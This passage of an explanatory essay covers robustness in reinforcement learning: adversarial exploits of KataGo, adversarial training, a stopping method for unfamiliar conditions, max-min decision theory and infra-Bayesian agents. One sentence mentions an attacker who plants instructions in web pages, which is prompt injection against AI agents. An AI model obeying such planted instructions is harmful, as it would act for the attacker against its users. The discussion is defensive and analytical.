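Most of the new attacks were not new in kind. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, KataGo's developer noted that the attacks on the nine-round program and the vision transformer exploit the same basic weakness as the original attack. Tseng and colleagues found that the differences between the attacks look subtle to people, and a person can easily teach a novice to defend against all of them. The programs had learned to handle particular examples without learning the general idea behind them. Because the vision transformer had the weakness too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from self-play, where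 each side faces only an opponent with the same blind spots.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) had more success with a network that mixes the two designs. The network reduced one adversary program's success rate from 70% to 24%. A newly trained adversary would be a harder test.

KataGo remains extremely strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 it played three games against Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human. Shin lost the first badly and won the second with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He won the match 2–1 (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). A month later, the former champion Ke Jie said that people can now beat the best programs by exploiting a flaw of this sort, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*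 (2026) quotes him but gives no game records, so his claim is weaker evidence than the measured win rates.

### Wider sets and more adversaries

Enlarging the uncertainty set covers more cases, but it can make the agent too cautious, and widening the range of one parameter doesn't prepare the agent for other kinds of change. In the two-route example, a wide enough range of ice probabilities sends the robot the long way even when ice is rare, and no range of ice probabilities prepares it for a closed bridge.

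In Go, widening the set means training against more attacks. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, so they think training against a large enough collection might produce a robust program. But finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. They suggest developing faster ways to generate attacks, or using methods such as PSRO, which builds a population of strategies by repeatedly adding best responses to the existing ones.

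Training with varied adversaries can help. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a game in which an agent trained by self-play earned 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with an adversarial partner, which exploited the agent's reliance on players passing each other clockwise. Agents trained with adversaries scored well against two types of attack, so protection carried over between the two types, although both came from the same family of methods.

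Other results show new weaknesses replacing old ones. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacked a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Adversarial training cut successful attacks at the network's main weak point from 36,610 to 1,339, but most of a new adversary's successful attacks then came at a different weak point. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a new opponent against the best policy from each of several two-player training methods, and every policy eventually lost more than half its games.

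### Recognising unfamiliar conditions and stopping

An agent that cannot prepare for every environment might at least notice when its training no longer applies, and stop or hand over to a person. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) gives a method for this, with guarantees, in imitation learning, where an agent copies an expert instead of learning from rewards. The method needs no uncertainty set, and the new environment can differ from the training environment in any way as long as the states, actions and costs are the same.

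In place of a set, the agent needs data from both environments. In the training environment, it sees what the expert did in each state. In the new one, it sees only which states the expert passed through, as in dashcam footage that does not record the steering. The agent must meet two conditions, for some small ε:

- **Completeness:** in the training environment, it stops early in at most a fraction ε of episodes.
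- **Soundness:** in the new environment, its expected cost before stopping exceeds the expert's over the same period by at most ε.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. An agent that never stops is complete, and one that stops immediately is sound.

The algorithm, SeqRejectron, works as follows when the policies are deterministic:

1. Keep every candidate policy that agrees with all of the expert's recorded actions.
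2. Choose any one of these to control the agent.
3. Use the expert's paths through the new environment to select a small group of the others as validators.
4. Run the chosen policy, and stop at the first state where any validator would act differently.

For example, suppose all the demonstrations come from dry roads. Two candidate policies may act the same on every dry road but differ in how hard they brake on ice. The robot cannot tell from the demonstrations which one the expert would follow, so it stops.

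A small group of validators is enough because of a minimax argument. Imagine a game in which an adversary picks the candidate that is secretly the expert, and the designer picks k validators. The designer loses if the expert is the first to disagree with the controlling policy, because the agent then makes a mistake before any validator stops it. If the designer knew the adversary's probabilities, drawing the validators from the same distribution would make the expert just one of k + 1 interchangeable draws. The chance that it is strictly first is then at most 1/(k + 1). By the minimax theorem, the designer can do as well without knowing the adversary's probabilities. Twenty validators keep the chance below 5%, however long the episode and however many candidates there are. (The full algorithm combines several such groups to turn this average into a high-probability guarantee.)

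With a million candidate policies, about 2.1 million expert trajectories from each environment are enough for the bound to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the agent stops in at most 10% of training-environment episodes and that its excess cost is at most 10% of the largest possible cost. Fewer may be enough in practice. Policies that randomise can require more, because the number of labelled trajectories must sometimes grow like 1/ε³ instead of 1/ε².

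The need for trajectories from the new environment is a bigger restriction, because an expert must already have operated there. The method suits a planned move to a new city better than a sudden failure on the road. If an opponent adapts, as in Go, old trajectories may also be of little use for predicting its next strategy. For that case, Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep updating the program while adversaries try to learn how to beat it.

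Soundness also covers only the costs incurred before the agent stops. A delivery robot can often wait at the roadside for help, but a humanoid that freezes mid-stride will fall. Designers therefore need a safe fallback for every state in which the agent might stop, and that fallback has to work in the same unfamiliar conditions.

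## When worst-case policies are worth their cost

Even with a well-chosen uncertainty set, a max-min policy gives up return in likely environments for a guarantee the agent may never need. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the designers know, what they could lose, and whether anything in the environment reacts to the agent.

### The case for max-min

The usual argument for worst-case policies is that the probabilities needed to compute an average are unknown. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, illustrates this with a puzzle that Richard Bellman posed in 1956. A hiker walks one mile into a forest, at a right angle to a straight road, takes a nap, and wakes up not knowing which direction the road is in. Walking a mile in any direction and then following a circle around the starting point always reaches the road, after at most 1 + 2π, or about 7.28 miles. In 1957,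 Isbell found a path that never takes more than about 6.40 miles. The hiker could instead assume that all directions are equally likely and minimise the average distance, but has no evidence for this assumption.

In the puzzle, the set of possibilities is known, because the road must be exactly a mile away. Barlevy notes that economists usually have no such set, and have to pick a benchmark model and a distance around it. Most uncertainty sets in reinforcement learning are also chosen this way, so designers who refuse to assign probabilities still have to decide which possibilities to include.

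The case for a worst-case policy is stronger when losses are irreversible, because a robot that wrecks itself on its first delivery can't make up the loss on later ones. But average-case planning can also be cautious, as in the example where ice on route A wrecked the robot, so max-min is useful mainly when the designers can't estimate the damage or its probability.

Max-min fits best when the environment responds to the policy. A poker opponent who studies the agent will look for its weaknesses, and so will an attacker who plants instructions in web pages. The worst case is a reasonable forecast against such opponents. It is a less reasonable forecast for hazards such as ice, which forms regardless of the route a robot chooses.

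### What the axioms require

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) identifies which rules of consistent preference lead to max-min choice. It starts from an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and urn B holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn pays $100. People tend to be indifferent between the colours but prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability explains this, because if black has less than an even chance in urn B, red must have more.

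A set of probabilities does explain it. Suppose someone thinks the chance of black in urn B is between 40% and 60%, and values each bet at its lowest expected payoff. Either bet on urn B is then worth $40, and either bet on urn A is worth $50.

The axioms are, in plain terms:

- **Order.** The person can rank any two options, and the rankings never go in a circle.
- **Continuity.** If one option is better than another, adding a small enough known chance of something worse does not reverse the ranking.
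- **Monotonicity.** An option that does at least as well in every state of the world is at least as good.
- **Certainty independence.** Mixing two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportions, does not change their ranking.
- **Uncertainty aversion.** If two options are equally good, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when the person acts as if maximising the lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of probability distributions.

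Expected utility theory has a stronger independence axiom, which covers mixtures with any third option. For example, each of the two bets on urn B can be mixed half and half with the bet on red. Black mixed with red wins exactly half the time whatever the urn contains, so it is worth $50. Red mixed with red is still worth $40. The stronger axiom requires these two mixtures to be equally good, which rules out any preference for hedging.

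The theorem shows that max-min choice can be coherent, but it doesn't tell anyone to be cautious. A single distribution is also a closed, convex set, so an ordinary expected-utility maximiser satisfies every axiom. The set also describes one person's preferences in one decision problem. As Barlevy points out, someone who follows max-min in the forest might not do so if the road were two miles away. (According to *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024), weakening the independence axiom further leads to the penalised adversaries described earlier.)

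### Remote disasters

The best-known objection to max-min comes from *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi, 1975), which argues against the account of justice that the philosopher John Rawls based on this rule. In the paper's example, a New Yorker has two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. Because the plane could crash, max-min selects the dull job, however unlikely a crash is and however good the other job. The same reasoning would rule out crossing a street. Harsanyi argues that max-min is reasonable only when it leads to much the same choice as maximizing expected utility.

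This objection is strong when the adversary can choose any possible outcome, but weaker when it must choose from a limited set of probabilities. Suppose the Chicago job is worth 10, the other job is worth 6, a fatal crash is worth −1,000,000, and the chance of a crash is at most one in a million. The worst-case value of the Chicago job is then about 9, so max-min selects it. But this reply works only if we know enough to rule out a higher risk, and the case for max-min began by assuming that we don't.

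The economist Lars Svensson made a related objection, that models at the edge of the set can determine the policy even if a reasonable prior would make them extremely unlikely. Barlevy replies that nobody can call a model unlikely without a probability distribution, and that a policy suited to the worst model often does well in similar ones. The first reply works for the hiker but is less convincing for an engineer who has fitted a nominal model to thousands of recorded transitions, because those records are evidence about which models are unlikely.

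### The belief behind a policy

Sims (2001), in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, objects that max-min violates the sure-thing principle: if one option is better whether or not some event happens, it is also better before anyone knows whether the event will happen. Someone who applies max-min separately to each choice in a series may make choices that don't fit any consistent set of beliefs, and could accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. In reply, Barlevy cites work by Yaari showing that expected-utility maximisers can also accept some bets of this kind, and concludes that the choice between the rules is a matter of taste.

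The more practical part of the objection is that a max-min policy can rest on an implicit belief that nobody would defend. Sims recommends working out this belief and discarding the policy if the belief makes no sense. The check is straightforward when a saddle point exists because, as Grand-Clément shows, the max-min policy is an ordinary optimal policy in one of its worst environments. If the adversary mixes several environments, the max-min policy is a best response to that mixture, which is called a least favourable distribution.

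Several distributions may justify the same policy, so the fair test uses the one closest to a realistic estimate. For route B, that is a 40% chance of ice. This is credible if the designers have records of only two days, both dry, because two dry days in a row would happen 36% of the time. If they have records of 20 days and only one had ice, a 40% chance is very hard to defend, because only about 1 in 1,900 20-day periods would have one icy day or none.

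Designers still can't replace robust planning with planning for the least favourable distribution. In the coin-tossing example, every policy is optimal when p = 1/2, including always taking the first action. But that policy never reaches the good state if p = 0.

The hiker's problem has no saddle point. Barlevy notes that no distribution over the road's location makes Isbell's path the shortest on average, so the check that Sims recommends cannot be done. This is because the hiker wants to limit the distance actually walked. A hiker who cared only about the expected distance could choose the starting direction at random, and the least favourable distribution would then make all directions equally likely.

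Sims thinks an uncertainty set that is too narrow is a more likely problem in practice than an absurd belief. The robust monetary policy models he reviewed allowed for errors in a few coefficients but left out larger uncertainties, such as whether inflation affects output in the long run. Robotics has the same problem when designers vary mass and friction but keep an inaccurate motor model.

### Measured costs and gains

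Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, measured the trade-off between nominal and worst-case returns in two small problems. In one, an operator decides when to repair a machine that wears out. In the other, a doctor chooses drug doses for a patient whose health may decline. Higher doses earn a lower reward because they are more invasive. The adversary could change each transition probability by up to τ, within a limit on the total change at each state. The returns below are scaled so that the ordinary optimal policy earns 100 in the nominal model.

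| Problem | τ | Ordinary policy, worst case | Robust policy, nominal model | Robust policy, worst case | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine repair | 0.05 | 91.74 | 99.28 | 91.90 | 0.82 |
| Machine repair | 0.09 | 85.46 | 97.81 | 86.62 | 0.65 |
| Drug dosing | 0.05 | 45.75 | 91.48 | 52.09 | 0.57 |
| Drug dosing | 0.09 | 31.51 | 89.56 | 38.69 | 0.59 |

The last column applies the break-even formula. For machine repair at τ = 0.09, the robust policy loses L = 2.19 in the nominal model and raises the worst-case value by G = 1.16, so q* is 2.19/3.35, or about 0.65. If the true model is either the nominal one or the one that is worst for the ordinary policy, a 65% chance of the latter is enough to justify the robust policy. The real threshold may be lower, because the robust policy may have a different worst model and so earn more than its worst-case value in this one.

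These are high thresholds for models at the edge of the set. The repair policy gives up little nominal return but improves the worst case very little. The dosing policy gives up about a tenth of the nominal return and improves the worst case by about 7 points, which still leaves the worst case below 40 at τ = 0.09.

Goyal and Grand-Clement also tried a less pessimistic set, in which every transition probability is a mixture of a few shared factors. In the dosing problem, for example, a patient's genetics might affect every transition at once. The adversary can change each factor, but can't choose separate errors for every state. For machine repair, the max-min policy for this set was the ordinary policy. For drug dosing at τ = 0.05, the two policies had the same nominal return and worst-case value.

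In a test on 10,000 randomly altered models, with each probability changed by up to 0.05, the robust dosing policy for shared factors earned 82.1 on average, and the one for separate errors earned 74.5. Planning for separate errors therefore reduced the average return even when the nominal model was wrong. Because the errors were random, the test provides little evidence about errors that all push in the same harmful direction.

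### Setting the degree of caution

Bertsimas and Sim proposed a budget of uncertainty, which limits how much can go wrong at once. In Goyal and Grand-Clement's version for shared factors, each of a factor's S next-state probabilities can move by up to τ, but their total movement can't exceed √S × τ. With 10 states, the limit is about 3.2τ instead of 10τ. The limit uses a square root because independent errors partly cancel when added. The uncertainty set can therefore protect against errors in the expected next value without containing every plausible combination of errors.

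Delage and Mannor's **percentile criterion** (2010) maximises the return that a policy achieves with a chosen probability, given a distribution over models. In the earlier example of a robot with two gaits, the fast gait earns at least 8 on eight of the ten floors and the careful gait at least 7, so an 80% criterion selects the fast gait. On nine of the ten floors, the fast gait earns at least 4 and the careful gait at least 6, so a 90% criterion selects the careful gait. The criterion doesn't account for how bad the excluded cases are, so at 80% it selects the fast gait even if the worst floor would destroy the robot. This makes it a poor choice when losses are irreversible.

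**Bayesian sets.** Petrik and Russell's smaller sets, described earlier, reduce caution only where the guarantee does not need it.

**Soft-robust averages.** Max-min gives every distribution in the set equal standing and excludes all others, as *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) points out. A softer approach puts a prior μ on the distributions themselves and maximises

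E_μ[ φ( E_p[X] ) ]

where X is the return, p is a distribution drawn from μ, and φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, this is an ordinary average over models. The more sharply φ curves downwards, the more weight bad models receive.

Suppose the designers are 80% sure that the chance of ice is 5%, and otherwise think it is 65%. Route A has an expected return of 9.5 in the first case and 3.5 in the second, for an average of 8.3. That is higher than route B's return of 6, but max-min selects route B because route A could return only 3.5 in expectation. With φ(x) = −exp(−bx), the choice switches from A to B as b rises past about 0.6.

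Designers can also calculate several policies and report the nominal and worst-case return of each, a trade-off that Xu and Mannor studied in 2006. If the robot takes route A with probability x and the nominal chance of ice is 5%, its nominal return is 6 + 3.5x and its worst-case return is 6 − 6x. Raising the worst-case return by one unit therefore lowers the nominal return by about 0.58 units, and whoever bears the loss can decide whether to accept that trade-off.

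One way to trace the curve is to maximise

λ × (nominal return) + (1 − λ) × (worst-case value)

for different values of λ. As with the restricted Nash response, λ measures trust in the model. The robot switches from route B to route A when λ rises above 0.63. At that point, the implied chance of ice is 0.63 × 0.05 + 0.37, which is again 40%.

### Plans that reverse themselves

A max-min agent that reconsiders as it learns more may abandon its own plan. Suppose a road is muddy with probability exactly 1/3, and otherwise snowy or dry in unknown proportions. A robot always gets through on a dry road, but on any other road it must fit either snow chains or mud tyres before it can tell which it needs.

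Before setting out, the robot compares chains with mud tyres. Chains succeed on snowy and dry roads, which together have a probability of exactly 2/3. Mud tyres succeed on muddy and dry roads, which together could have a probability as low as 1/3. The robot therefore plans to use chains.

It then learns that the road isn't dry. The chance of mud is now between 1/3 and 1, depending on how likely snow was. Tyres succeed at least 1/3 of the time, but chains might never succeed, so the robot switches to tyres. This lowers the guarantee that it had at the start from 2/3 to 1/3. (If it can toss a coin between chains and tyres, it does that instead, and the original guarantee falls to 1/2.)

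The reversal happens because the adversary can use a different model at each stage. At the start, the worst case for tyres is that the road is never dry, but later the adversary can switch to the worst case for chains, in which it is never snowy. Epstein and Schneider showed in 2003 that such reversals cannot occur if the set of beliefs is rectangular, meaning that it contains every combination of first-stage and later probabilities. In this example, the rectangular set includes a model in which the road is certainly muddy. The robot then chooses tyres from the start and keeps to that choice, but it no longer uses its knowledge that the chance of mud is 1/3, and its guarantee is only 1/3.

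### Infra-Bayesian agents

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's 2020 theory of infra-Bayesianism avoids the reversal in a different way. It is meant for agents whose hypotheses do not include the true environment, or whose environment responds to their policy. In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working agents of this kind, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*.

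The agent stores a set of evaluators. Each consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and assigns to a return f the value

λ E_μ[f] + b

The agent chooses the policy whose lowest value over the set of evaluators is highest. It can average over possibilities that have meaningful probabilities and take the worst case over those that don't. With only one evaluator, it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent.

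The offset b keeps the agent to its original plan. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent adds the return it would have earned there to b. In the tyre example, snow has probability s and a dry road has probability 2/3 − s. After learning that the road isn't dry, the robot still counts 2/3 − s as an offset. Chains are then worth s + (2/3 − s) = 2/3 under every model, while tyres are worth 1/3 + (2/3 − s), which can be as low as 1/3. The robot therefore still uses chains, as planned, and doesn't need a rectangular set.

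Aryal and colleagues tested the agents on problems in which the state never changes. One has two slot machines whose payout probabilities can change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It beat the worst of the Bayesian agents, whose priors each put all their weight on one corner of the range. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second machine, so this result is weak evidence against Bayesian methods in general.

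Another test was Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box containing 1. Taking only the closed box is better when the predictor is more than 55% accurate, and the agent did so. But the agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy, so this tested whether it could account for a predictor, not whether it could reason about the worst case.

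The most informative test is a trap in which the agent must learn which of two machines pays out 70% of the time and which pays out 30%. In a risky world, the better-paying machine also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned a prior probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent planned for the worse of the two kinds of world. The table shows results for Bayesian agents that always chose the machine with the higher expected return.

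| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Rate of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian agent with the right prior in risky worlds and did far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its regret was about 100 times the Bayesian agent's, because it almost always played the machine that paid less.

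The experiment did not include a Bayesian agent with a moderate prior. The regret figures imply that each play of the trapped machine adds 9.6 to regret on average, while avoiding the better machine in a safe world adds 0.4. By the break-even formula, once an agent knows which machine pays more, it should avoid that machine if the chance of a risky world is above 0.4/(0.4 + 9.6), or 4%. A Bayesian agent with a 50% prior on a risky world would therefore also have been cautious. The result shows the danger of a confident and wrong prior, and a designer could also reduce that danger by choosing a less confident prior.

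Aryal and colleagues have not yet extended the agents to problems with many steps or large sets of hypotheses. In these tests, the infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses also included the true kind of world, so the experiments don't show how it performs when the true kind is missing, which is the problem the theory was meant to solve.
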